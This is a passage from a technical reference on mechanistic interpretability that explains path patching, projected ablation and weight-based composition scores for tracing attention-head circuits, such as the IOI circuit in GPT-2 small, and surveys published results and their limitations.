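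ACDC, a 2023 method, automates the search but still needs the compute to patch edges one at a time. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, ACDC starts at the output and moves backwards through the graph. It patches each edge, deletes the edge if the effect is smaller than a chosen threshold, and otherwise goes on to the edges that feed into it. Edge attribution patching takes much less compute because it uses gradients to approximate every edge's effect to first order, which requires only a handful of forward and backward passes. The approximation is least reliable where a softmax or an MLP responds nonlinearly to the change.

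In *Accelerated Path Patching* (APP), Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) apply the full method to fewer heads. They first remove heads with a pruning algorithm that scores each head from its weights and activations. A second version scores the difference between activations on the original and corrupted prompts, so that it keeps heads that respond to the task. They then run path patching on the heads that survive either version. They include a head automatically if its effect exceeds the average by a set number of standard deviations, rather than having a researcher judge which effects are large enough.

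The accelerated search was tested on five tasks in four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Pruning removed 56% of the heads on average, and the search needed about 60% to 93% less computation than path patching alone. But it missed some heads. For IOI in GPT-2 small, path patching alone found 21 heads that restored 97% of the logit difference, while the accelerated search found 19 heads that restored 82%. In GPT-2 large, the accelerated search recovered only 48% of the heads in the IOI circuit that path patching alone found. Neither method patched MLPs, which is a serious omission for tasks that rely heavily on them, such as recalling facts.

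An automated search can also return different edges from run to run. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on the same copying task, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits had different edges, but a circuit found with rare words generally also worked with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. An edge that appears in only one run may be one of several that would have worked equally well, so the researchers recommend keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

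### Dependence on the choice of prompts

Path patching can only detect information that differs between the two prompts. If a head writes the same information on both prompts, such as that the next token should be a name, swapping its output changes nothing, even if the reader depends heavily on that information.

Wang and colleagues tested the two signals from the S-inhibition heads by replacing the heads' output with their output on six kinds of altered prompt. The results show how much the choice of altered prompt matters. This was ordinary activation patching, so the change reached every later component, but the choice matters in the same way when patching a single path. The resulting logit differences were as follows.

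| Signal about the name | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A researcher would measure a drop of 1.10 after changing only the names to unrelated ones, but a drop of 6.71 from the same four heads after inverting both signals. For the duplicate-token and induction heads, patching outputs from prompts with a different position signal produced at least 88% of the drop seen for the S-inhibition heads, while patching from prompts with a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8%.

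This dependence helps researchers ask precise questions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to what head 5.6 receives reduced that to 82.5%, while replacing 50 with another number left it at 88.0%. Head 6.1 behaved similarly. The researchers suggest that both heads detect whether a number precedes the hyphen. If so, noise disrupts that signal but replacing the number preserves it, so the replacement isolates the heads that respond to which number it is.

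A connection can also matter on one task and not on another. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium, where inhibition heads again steer the heads that copy the name. It then studied a task where the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. Patching the connection from the same inhibition heads into the copying heads' queries improved the logit difference by about 1% to 3%. The inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours, so they did not usefully steer the copying heads. Other heads, which collect information from the question, steered the copying heads instead.

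When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that the colour circuit worked more like the IOI circuit, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. The connection could still carry a signal, although the colour prompts had not produced a good one. A researcher who had tested only the colour task might therefore have wrongly concluded that the connection was unimportant.

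Even small changes to the IOI prompts can create cases that the original contrast did not test. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence about Mary just before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. Repeating "John" instead gave a logit difference of 3.64 and an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra sentence did not by itself cause the drop. The S-inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary", which was absent from the prompts used to find the circuit.

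One response is to test a range of replacement values instead of a single contrast. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a circuit as patching-robust if it stays faithful for every value in a specified range for the activations outside it, and uses formal verification to prove this. The proof doesn't cover values outside that range.

### Mixed states

In pass C, the residual stream contains one head's output from a prompt with three unrelated names and every other head's output from a prompt about Mary and John. Probably no text would produce that combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their normal distribution. In some of its synthetic networks, such activations trigger an otherwise unused pathway, and the output still matches the researcher's hypothesis.

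Keeping the two prompts similar reduces the problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a result by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and inserted activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add the rule that paths corrupted at the same time should all get the same replacement input. Suppose a later component averages three copies of a signal. Taking all three from one other prompt gives an average the model could have produced, but taking them from three different prompts may not.

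Researchers can also check for unusual states directly. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, records the mean and covariance of each component's activations on normal inputs. It then computes how far a patched activation is from the mean, relative to how much activations usually vary in that direction (the Mahalanobis distance), and by default flags distances above 2. That threshold needs to be higher for long vectors, because an ordinary 64-entry query drawn from a Gaussian distribution would have a distance of about 8.

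### Inserting corrupted values and restoring clean ones

Wang and colleagues' version of path patching is a form of noising, since it inserts corrupted information into an otherwise working run. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and restores the clean information along one path. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' test is closer to denoising, since only the listed paths receive the original input.

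Reversing the IOI experiment with the same corrupted prompt would not work. That prompt has three unrelated names, so even if the name movers received the right query and attended to the right position, there would be no "Mary" there to copy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns more generally that a clean value may be incompatible with a corrupted context. A better corrupted prompt would keep both names but have Mary give the drink, so that the answer becomes "John". Restoring the original queries should then shift the name movers' attention back to "Mary". Restoring the contribution of only one S-inhibition head might achieve little, because the other three would still direct that attention to "John".

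### Many directions in one connection

Path patching replaces everything that a reader receives from a writer. A query in GPT-2 small has 64 entries, and the same drop in logit difference could come from a change in one direction or in all 64. The size of the drop also doesn't show what the signal encodes. Wang and colleagues needed the separate experiments with altered names and positions to find that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, and they still don't know exactly what the position signal contains. It seems to encode the distance between the two mentions of "John" rather than an absolute position. The logit difference changed only from 3.56 to 3.57 when they patched in the heads' outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the mentions.

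The framework of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues does allow a finer division. The researcher must choose a subspace, and can then rewrite any activation as its projection onto that subspace plus the remainder, treat the two parts as separate nodes in the graph, and patch each one on its own.

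## Projected ablation: removing what lies in the reader's subspace

Projected ablation uses the reader's weights to split the writer's output h into two parts, and removes one of them. If P is the orthogonal projection onto the read subspace, the head's new output is

h′ = h − Ph

Here Ph is the channel and h − Ph is the complement. A mean-preserving form is

h′ = h − P(h − h̄)

where h̄ is the head's average output over a reference set of texts. This leaves the complement alone and sets the channel to its average value, Ph̄. The algebra and worked numbers that follow are this reference's own, apart from those credited to a named paper.

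### Building the projection

P is computed from the singular value decomposition of the read matrix R. The right singular vectors with nonzero singular values form the columns of a matrix V, and P = VVᵀ. For a query in GPT-2 small, V has 64 columns. Here too, R includes the learned layer normalisation weights, because the rows of W_Q alone would span a different subspace.

The code must apply the projection to the single head's output h. Applying it to the layer's combined attention output would be a mistake similar to the one Huang found. Because h = W_O r, replacing W_O with (I − P)W_O has the same effect as subtracting Ph from h on every input.

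In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) checked how evenly heads read their subspaces in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The largest singular value of each query and key matrix was less than 1,000 times the smallest, and usually much less. These readers therefore use every dimension available to them, but they can amplify some directions far more than others. P weights all directions equally, so the length of Ph poorly predicts how much the reader's input will change.

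The mean-preserving form matters because part of a component's output can be nearly constant and still essential. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into subcomponents and describes one in a layer's attention output that behaves like a bias. Ablating the layer's other output subcomponents lowered the probability of the correct token only from 0.547 to 0.498, but ablating the bias-like one essentially destroyed performance, probably because it sets the typical size of later activations. Setting Ph to zero could remove a constant like this along with the information of interest.

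Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) use a similar formula to the mean-preserving form in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They approximate an activation a by a sum of feature vectors, â, and test whether the model's performance depends on what â captures by replacing a with E[a] + (a − â). They compare the resulting drop in performance with the drop from ordinary mean ablation. If we take h as the activation and h̄ + P(h − h̄) as its approximation, their formula reduces to h − P(h − h̄). The effect of mean-ablating the whole head likewise gives a scale for the effect of the projected ablation.

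### At the reader's input, projecting is the same as cutting the path

Let x be the residual stream at the reader's input, including the writer's contribution h. The complement h − Ph is orthogonal to every row of R, so R(h − Ph) = 0 and Rh = RPh. Therefore

R(x − h) = Rx − Rh = Rx − RPh = R(x − Ph)

On the left, the reader receives the stream without the writer's contribution, as it does when we cut the path between them. On the right, it receives the stream without the projection of that contribution. The two sides are equal for every x and h, provided P covers the whole read subspace. The equality also holds for the mean-preserving form, which replaces h with h − h̄, and a bias in the reader adds the same constant to both sides. Franco and colleagues use the same fact when they note that a head computes its attention only from the stream's projection into that head's subspace.

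A full projection at the reader's input adds no information beyond path patching with the MLPs frozen. The experiment becomes narrower only when the projection P covers fewer directions. Researchers can choose these directions using the weights or activations.

### How the normalisation scale breaks the identity

Let σ(x) be the divisor that layer normalisation computes from the stream x. After a path cut, the reader receives R(x − h)/σ(x − h), and after a projection it receives R(x − Ph)/σ(x − Ph). The numerators are equal, but the divisors usually aren't, because removing h changes the stream's norm by a different amount than removing Ph does.

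Suppose σ is 1 in the clean run, 0.96 without h and 0.99 without Ph. The path cut makes the reader's input about 4.2% larger than it would be with the clean divisor, and the projection makes it about 1.0% larger. If the reader is a query with no bias, the larger input scales up all its attention scores by the same factor, which concentrates attention on the positions that already have the highest scores. The results of the two experiments would differ even though both remove the same information from the reader's input.

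Freezing the divisor at its clean value makes the identity exact again. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, in effect do this by rescaling the vector to be removed by the clean divisor and subtracting it after normalisation. The change in scale was probably small in their experiments. In most cases they removed projections onto fewer than 20 directions, after which the cosine similarity between the old and new streams was generally above 0.999 and the length had typically changed by less than 1%. With a larger removal, the frozen and unfrozen versions could differ noticeably, because the frozen version measures only the loss of the signal, while the unfrozen one also includes the rescaling that the model would perform.

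### At the writer's output, every later reader receives the change

Researchers can also subtract Ph where the head adds its output to the stream. Every later component then receives h − Ph, but the identity holds only for the reader that defined P.

A four-dimensional example shows how removing what reader A reads affects reader B. The writer's output is h = (3, 2, 1, 0). Reader A takes the dot product of h with (1, 0, 0, 0), and reader B takes the dot product of h with (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0).

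| Intervention | Output that B receives | A's reading | B's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2, 1, 0) | 3 | 3.4 |
| Whole-head ablation | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Projection at the writer | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 0 | 1.6 |
| Path cut into A | (3, 2, 1, 0) | 0 | 3.4 |

Projection at the writer removes more than half of B's reading, even though we built P without reference to B. The loss is the overlap between the two reading directions times what A was reading, 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. It would be zero only if the directions were orthogonal. Whole-head ablation removes even more of B's reading, and only the path cut leaves it unchanged.

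In a real model, projecting at the writer may also change A's input through the components in between. Projecting at A's input avoids this.

Franco and Crovella compared the two placements on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They projected an earlier head's output onto a few directions that a later head used for its attention. They then subtracted the projection either from the earlier head's output (which they call a global intervention) or only from the later head's input (a local intervention). As a control, they used the same number of directions chosen at random from those the later head did not use.

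Either the global or the local intervention could have the larger effect. The researchers suggest that global interventions have more impact where several connections share a signal, and local ones where other components modify the signal on its way. For connections into name mover 9.6 at the last token, both interventions lowered the head's attention scores, but the global ones generally made the model worse at the task, while the local ones made it better.

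A projection at the writer affects all downstream readers, which can also be useful. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) removes a 20-dimensional subspace carrying positional information from the heads that write it. This raises the model's loss by 0.0117 nats, compared with 0.0011 for a random subspace of the same size. Recording how much each later head's attention changes then helps locate the readers, which here are mostly in layer 2.

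### Removing the channel at an angle

It is possible to spare B while still changing the writer's output, by subtracting a vector that A reads and B doesn't. The vector (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) is orthogonal to B's reading direction, and subtracting 3.75 times this vector from h gives

h′ = (0, 4.25, 1, 0)

Now A reads 0 and B still reads 3.4. This is an oblique removal, because the vector we subtract no longer lies along A's reading direction. It lengthens h from 3.74 to 4.37, whereas an orthogonal projection can only shorten h. It also raises h's second entry from 2 to 4.25, so a third component that reads only that entry would receive more than twice its usual input.

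The side effects grow as the reading directions of A and B become more alike. If c is the cosine between them, the subtracted vector has length 3/√(1 − c²), which is 3.75 in the example, where c = 0.6, and about 21 when c = 0.99. When the two directions coincide, no subtraction can change A's reading without changing B's. Oblique removal therefore works best when there are few other readers whose readings must stay unchanged and they overlap little with the target. It is also more likely than orthogonal removal to push the stream into a state that the model never produces on real text.

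### How much readers overlap by chance

A random vector has on average a twelfth of its squared length inside a 64-dimensional read subspace, because each squared coordinate of a random unit vector averages 1/768 in any orthonormal basis. In a basis whose first 64 vectors span the subspace, the expected share is

64/768 = 1/12 ≈ 8.3%

The subspaces of unrelated readers therefore overlap a little. If we remove a vector from the stream to change one reader's input, on average 8.3% of that vector's squared length (about 29% of its length) lies in another reader's randomly oriented subspace.

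Small overlaps add up because there are so many readers. A single layer has 12 queries, and twelve 64-dimensional subspaces can span the stream, since 12 × 64 = 768. If those subspaces were mutually orthogonal, every direction in h would have a component in at least one of them, and a thirteenth reader would have to overlap with the others. No oblique removal could then leave them all unaffected, because only the zero vector is orthogonal to every subspace in a set that spans the stream.

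A head in layer 5 has six layers after it, which contain 6 × 12 × 3 = 216 query, key and value subspaces. Averaged over all directions, each subspace contains 1/12 of a direction's squared length, so the shares add up to an average of 216/12 = 18, however the subspaces are arranged. Counting the MLPs and the unembedding would raise this total. Franco and Crovella found signs of this overlap in practice, with most earlier heads writing at least something into each later head's query or key subspace.

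Wang calculates that a randomly oriented writer and reader in GPT-2 small have an expected squared composition score of exactly 1/768. Across the models in that study, however, 70% to 89% of head pairs were far from chance, with some strongly aligned and others less aligned than chance would predict. Trained readers may also overlap with one another much more or much less than the 8.3% expected by chance, so a researcher projecting at the writer should calculate the overlap for the readers that matter.

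### A key reader and a fixed query

A key can read 64 dimensions, but a single query responds to only one of them. The attention score between a query at position i and a key at position j is

s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = (W_Kᵀ W_Q x_i) · x_j

For a fixed x_i, the score depends on x_j only through its dot product with v = W_Kᵀ W_Q x_i. Adding a vector orthogonal to v to x_j can change the key without changing this score. Franco and colleagues prove a related result for signals made from a chosen set of a head's singular vectors. The key-side direction that best matches a given query-side signal is that signal multiplied by W_Kᵀ W_Q.

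For one query, removing the component of h along v changes the score as much as removing the projection onto all 64 dimensions, if the normalisation divisor stays fixed. But v depends on the text and the query's position, so queries at later positions will generally have different directions, and together they may use the whole subspace. Projecting out v alone tests one attention decision, whereas projecting out all 64 dimensions removes everything that any query could read through this key.

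Even an ablation that changes the scores may leave the attention weights unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If three positions have scores of 4, 2 and 2 after the usual division by a constant, the first receives 78.7% of the attention. It still receives 78.7% if an ablation lowers all three scores by 1, but its share falls to 57.6% if the ablation lowers only the first score by 1.

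For small changes c_j in the scores, the attention weight A_s on position s changes by approximately

A_s (c_s − Σ_j A_j c_j)

which is zero when all the c_j are equal. Franco and colleagues use this relationship when they rank the signals behind an attention decision, and they recalculate the head's attention over all positions each time they remove one. An earlier version of their method used a linear substitute for the softmax. Replacing that and identifying signals more precisely reduced the average IOI graph in GPT-2 small from 639 connections to 154.

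For a key reader, zeroing the channel and preserving its mean produce the same attention pattern if we intervene at every position the query can attend to. The two versions then differ by the same vector, Ph̄, at each position, which shifts all of the query's scores by v · h̄, and the softmax is unchanged by a constant shift. This equality doesn't hold if layer normalisation uses different divisors at different positions, or if we intervene at only some positions. It also doesn't extend to a query reader, because a change in the query generally affects each key's score differently.

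### Rotary positions

Instead of GPT-2's position vectors, many newer models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The score then becomes

s_ij = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ Θ_{i−j} (W_K x_j)

where Θ_{i−j} is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two positions. The direction that matters at position j is now W_Kᵀ Θᵀ_{i−j} W_Q x_i, so the same query can respond to a different direction at every key position.

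The rotation Θ doesn't affect the full projection because it is invertible, so Θ W_K has the same row space as W_K and the path-projection identity still holds. It does matter when removing fewer directions, since a direction that carries the signal at one distance may not carry it at another. Franco and colleagues first apply an equivalent transformation to the stream vectors, so they can use one fixed query-key matrix for every position. Their proof assumes that W_Q and W_K have full rank.

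How much the direction turns depends on which entries of the key carry the signal. Rotary encoding groups the entries into pairs, and each pair turns at its own rate. In Gemma 7B, keys have 128 pairs. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) finds that a head that responds to apostrophes carries meaning in a pair that turns by about 0.0002 radians per token. Over 1,000 tokens, that pair turns roughly 12 degrees, so a fixed direction would work fairly well. The fastest pair turns by one radian, or 57 degrees, per token. Some models leave part of each query and key unrotated, so a signal confined to those entries has the same direction at any distance. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) describes these entries as matching content independently of position.

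### Shared key and value heads

Unlike GPT-2, many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. We can calculate the chance overlap for three such models from the dimensions Wessel (2026) gives in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*.

| Model | Query heads per layer | Key-value heads per layer | Query heads sharing each key | Head width / stream width | Chance overlap |
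|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 1 | 64 / 768 | 8.3% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 8 | 4 | 2 | 256 / 2,304 | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32 | 8 | 4 | 128 / 4,096 | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 32 | 8 | 4 | 128 / 2,560 | 5.0% |

Overlap between unrelated readers is lower in Llama than in GPT-2 small, but heads that share a key matrix have identical key subspaces. Removing that subspace from the writer's output, or cutting the path into the shared key, affects all four heads in a group equally at the key. The same is true of shared values.

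The TransformerLens library, which Wessel used, can hide this sharing because it stores a separate copy of the key and value matrices for each query head, so that researchers can number heads the same way in every model. They can then edit one head's copy without changing the other three. That is a legitimate way to cut a single path, but the model itself computes only one key for the four heads. With a fixed query, researchers can still tell the heads apart by direction, because each head has its own W_Q and will generally respond to a different direction within the shared key subspace.

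### Copy suppression: when the reader is the unembedding

The most detailed published example of projecting a head's output uses head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this head does much the same thing on all kinds of text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

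Most of the head's effect on the loss reaches the logits directly, so the unembedding is the natural reader to study. Because it can read all 768 dimensions, the researchers narrowed the reader to one row of W_U at a time, the direction that determines a single token's logit.

Copy suppression-preserving ablation is an experiment designed to delete everything the head does except copy suppression. The ablation works as follows at each position where the head writes.

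1. Split the head's output into the separate vectors it brings from each earlier token, weighted by attention. These vectors sum to h.
2. Project each vector onto the unembedding row for the token it came from. The vector from "love" is projected onto the row for "love".
3. Keep the projection only if it is negative, meaning that it lowers that token's logit. Replace everything else with its mean.
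4. Apply the unembedding to the stream at this point to see which tokens the model currently predicts, a technique called the logit lens. Keep the contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that it predicts most strongly, and mean-ablate the rest.
5. Compare the model's final predictions with the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

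The score compares the average divergence after this procedure with the average after mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect:

1 − D_preserving / D_mean

On a sample of web text, the full procedure scored 76.9%. Restricting only what the head writes, in steps 2 and 3, scored 81.1%, and restricting only which tokens it writes about, in step 4, scored 95.2%. On the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most, the full procedure scored 88.1%.

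This is the reverse of projected ablation, because it keeps the channel and removes the rest of the head's output. It tests whether the channel is enough to reproduce the head's effect, whereas projected ablation tests whether the effect depends on the channel. The 76.9% therefore doesn't mean that deleting the channel would remove 76.9% of the effect.

The 76.9% score also doesn't mean that the channel accounts for 76.9% of the change in the logits, because KL divergence grows with the square of the logit change when changes are small. If the procedure lost the same fraction f of the change for every token, the score would be 1 − f², and a score of 76.9% would correspond to losing about 48%. The score also depends heavily on the measure used. McDougall and colleagues report 82% for the net change in loss but only 45% for the absolute change, in which helpful and harmful effects can't cancel.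 They attribute the lower figure mainly to the many predictions where the head is not very useful.

The researchers also applied the same procedure to every head in the last three layers. Head 10.7 scored highest, but many others exceeded 50%, so a score above one half is not enough to identify copy suppression. The weights provide better evidence, because they show that 10.7 does this for most of the vocabulary. When it attends to a token in isolation, that token is among the ten it suppresses most in 84.7% of cases.

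Readers overlap here too, because each token's logit reads its own direction. In 42% of the cases the researchers examined on real text, the head suppressed another token more than the one it attended to, although the attended token was still among the ten it suppressed most. In 90% of those cases the two tokens were related, like "prison" and "prisons". Such pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.52, so removing one token's direction from h would also change the other's logit. A single unembedding row may also be too narrow to capture what the head does.

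The same limitation was clearer on the head's input side. McDougall and colleagues recalculated the head's attention to each earlier token using only the part of the residual stream along that token's unembedding row, which recovered 25% of the head's effect. Adding the rows of related tokens, along with a fitted scale and offset for each token, raised this to 61%. The head's query evidently depends on more than the current prediction for the token it attends to.

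McDougall and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to projected ablation at the reader's input. They removed the correct name's unembedding direction from the outputs of the name movers and head 10.7, then passed the altered outputs only into the queries of later heads, with the normalisation scale frozen. Most of the backup name movers hardly responded. The signal that activates them must therefore lie largely outside the answer direction, which fits Rushing and Nanda's suggestion that heads also leave a signal when a task is done. The negative heads depended partly on the answer direction, but in head 10.7 the perpendicular part of the name movers' output contributed slightly more to the head's preference for the correct name than the part along that direction.

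## Finding the channel's few directions in the weights

Projecting out a query's whole read subspace removes 64 directions at once. To test a narrower channel, a researcher has to choose a few directions, and one way is to use only the model's weights. A direction is a candidate for the channel if the writer's weights can write strongly to it and the reader's weights respond strongly to it. This approach needs no prompts and little computation. Wang scored every eligible pair of components in GPT-2 small in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

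### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues introduced a single number for how well a reader's input directions line up with a writer's output directions:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Here W is the writer's W_OV, R is a matrix belonging to the reader, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If everything the writer can write is orthogonal to the read subspace, RW is zero and so is C. C reaches 1 only if both matrices have rank one and the direction W writes to is the one R reads from.

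For a later head, R is that head's W_OV for the value, W_QK for the key and W_QKᵀ for the query. These matrices generally have the same read subspaces as W_V, W_K and W_Q, but they weight the directions differently. Wang uses W_QK for keys because W_K can respond to a direction that no query ever matches. Such a direction can't change an attention score, but a measure based on W_K alone would count it in full.

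Wang's chance level for C² is 1/d for a stream of width d, which corresponds to C ≈ 0.036 in GPT-2 small. Scores far below 1 can still indicate a strong connection. For example, two heads that share all 64 directions and use them equally strongly have C² = 1/64, so C is only 0.125.

### Why single coordinates inside a head are arbitrary

The score measures a connection's strength but doesn't identify the directions that carry it. A head's value vector has 64 entries, and it is tempting to treat each entry as a possible channel. But we can take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix M, such as a rotation, and replace W_V with MW_V and W_O with W_O M⁻¹. All the values change, yet

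(W_O M⁻¹)(M W_V) = W_O W_V

so the head writes exactly the same output on every input (any value bias has to be multiplied by M too). The content of entry 12, say, depends on which of these equivalent versions training happened to produce. Deleting that entry from two equivalent versions of the head would remove different information.

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied single entries of this kind, which they call neurons. They looked for heads that help five Qwen and Gemma models copy a domain name or IP address from the prompt, and trained classifiers on the heads' activations to detect when a model was doing this. In Qwen3-8B, a classifier using one whole head separated the cases perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000 (0.5 is chance). A classifier using only the entry whose removal did the most damage reached 0.665. In Qwen3.5-4B, one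 entry worked almost as well as nine whole heads.

On records from an independent source, the whole-head classifiers still reached at least 0.971 in every model, but the single-entry classifiers fell below chance in three of the five models. Training can evidently concentrate a signal in one entry, but the way a head combines its values and output matrix doesn't require this.

### Decomposing the writer alone

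Singular value decomposition avoids this arbitrariness because it works on the product W_OV, which is the same for every choice of M. It rewrites the product as

W_OV = Σ_k s_k u_k v_kᵀ

In GPT-2 small the sum has 64 terms, numbered from 0 to 63. The input directions v_k have length one and are orthogonal to one another, and so do the output directions u_k. The singular values s_k are the gains, in decreasing order. If z is the attention-weighted average of the stream vectors that the head reads, then its output is

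h = Σ_k s_k (v_k · z) u_k

Each term, or component, measures how much of v_k is present in the input and writes a proportional amount of u_k.

Because the output directions are orthonormal, setting s_k to zero subtracts the projection of h onto u_k, apart from any contribution from the biases. This is a projected ablation at the writer's output, with P = u_k u_kᵀ. It removes only one direction, but it affects every later component that responds to u_k, not just one reader.

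A researcher can also decompose a head without choosing a downstream component. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a head as a channel gated by the singular vectors of its own matrices. Information passes between two tokens if they match a pair of singular directions of W_QK and activate an input direction of W_OV. They report that words that carry more information by themselves, such as "Newton" rather than "he", have larger projections onto the input directions of W_OV and so write more strongly into other words.

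A singular value decomposition of the head's weights alone can describe what the head tends to pick up, but not which downstream components use it. The singular values rank the directions by how strongly the head writes them, and a particular downstream component may not read the strongest ones.

### Bringing in the reader

For one component of the writer, the composition score simplifies to

C_k = ‖R u_k‖ / ‖R‖

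The gain s_k cancels, so C_k measures how well the reader picks up a direction regardless of how strongly the writer uses it. An identity that Wang proves then gives the score of the whole head as a weighted average,

C² = Σ_k q_k C_k²

where q_k is the component's share of the writer's total squared gain, s_k² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values.

This average can hide a strong but narrow channel. Suppose one component accounts for 2% of the squared gain and has a score of 0.30, more than eight times the chance level. If the other 63 components are at chance, the whole head scores only about 0.055, or one and a half times the chance level. Another head could reach the same 0.055 with all 64 components slightly above chance. Only the individual component scores distinguish these two cases.

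The writer's directions may still not match the way the reader combines them. Suppose a writer has two output directions, u₀ and u₁, with gains of 2 and 1, and the reader responds only to (u₀ + u₁)/√2. The product RW has rank one, so the reader receives only one number from this writer, even though both components score 0.71, which could suggest two channels. Projecting out u₀ + u₁ removes all of that number, while deleting either component alone leaves part of it.

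Decomposing RW finds this combined direction. If a_k is one of the product's output directions, then Rᵀa_k is the corresponding direction in the stream, and projecting it out of h removes that part of the reader's input. These directions depend on both matrices, so the same writer will generally have different channel directions for different readers. Taking the components from the writer and ranking them against the reader is a compromise between decomposing the writer alone and decomposing the product.

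### One component from each inhibition head

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used this compromise on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They first tried the whole-head composition score, but pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Splitting the writer into its 64 components made the known connections much clearer.

The score between component 2 of head 8.6 (written 8.6.2) and the attention matrix W_QK of name mover 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's components. Each of the other S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9 and 8.10) also had one component that dominated its connection to 9.9.

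Merullo and colleagues then edited the weights to remove one component at a time and measured the effect on IOI prompts. Their inhibition score is the name mover's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name, so it is 1 when all the attention goes to "Mary" and −1 when all of it goes to "John". Removing the component with the highest composition score generally reduced the inhibition score by 7% to 14%. The exception was head 7.3, where the edit had little effect by itself even though the head's weights also showed a dominant component.

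A drop of 7% to 14% is modest, but the other inhibition heads were intact in each test. When the researchers instead kept only the components that connect most strongly to 9.9, the average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to about 0.3. Keeping only each inhibition head's component 0, which has the largest gain, left a score of 0.04. Choosing directions by the writer's gain alone would have missed most of this channel.

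These edits change the writer head's output, so a component's effect on head 9.9 may be indirect. For example, a component of head 7.9 could also affect 9.9 through layer 8 or an MLP.

Merullo and colleagues also replaced an inhibition head's output with different multiples of one component's output direction. This bypassed the head's attention, so the head could not add information from the prompt. They used 200 prompts, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first. Moving component 8.10.1 in one direction shifted head 9.9's attention away from the first name, and moving it in the other direction shifted attention away from the second, whatever the names were. Random heads and components outside the proposed channels did not have this effect.

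This fits the position signal that the original IOI study found in the S-inhibition heads. It also gives a specific direction that can carry the signal, and the researchers tested that direction for a subspace-patching illusion.

### Two directions, three directions and no clear result

Duplicate-token head 3.0 writes a signal that the inhibition heads read through their values. Merullo and colleagues found that two of head 3.0's components, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, scored far higher than the others against component 7.9.6. In long sequences of random tokens, the directions of these two components largely separated repeated tokens from tokens that had appeared only once. Adding combinations of the two directions to the residual stream at the names also changed which name the mover head attended to.

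The number of useful directions can depend on the task. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, then the same list reordered with one object missing, and asked it to supply that object. When the list had more than two objects, changing one inhibition component mostly moved attention between the first and last objects, while changing three together could select objects in between.

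Setting the three components according to the position of the correct answer raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64% to 86%. Accuracy on lists of eight rose to about 51%, close to the unedited model's accuracy on lists of four. At around nine or ten objects, the regions of this three-dimensional space that selected each object became small and fragmented. The researchers had to know the answer to choose the setting, so the gains show that the later heads can respond to these settings, but not that the model can produce them by itself.

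For key composition, by contrast, no component of previous-token head 4.11 stood out when the researchers scored it against induction head 5.5. The heads could still communicate through many directions, or through one that is a mix of head 4.11's singular vectors, as in the two-component example.

### A map of the whole network

Wang kept the whole-head score and used it to look for connections throughout the network, without starting from a known task. The August 2026 preprint maps seven models, including their heads, MLP neurons, embeddings and unembedding. Before scoring the weights, Wang folded the fixed part of layer normalisation into each reader and removed the part of each writer that normalisation would delete.

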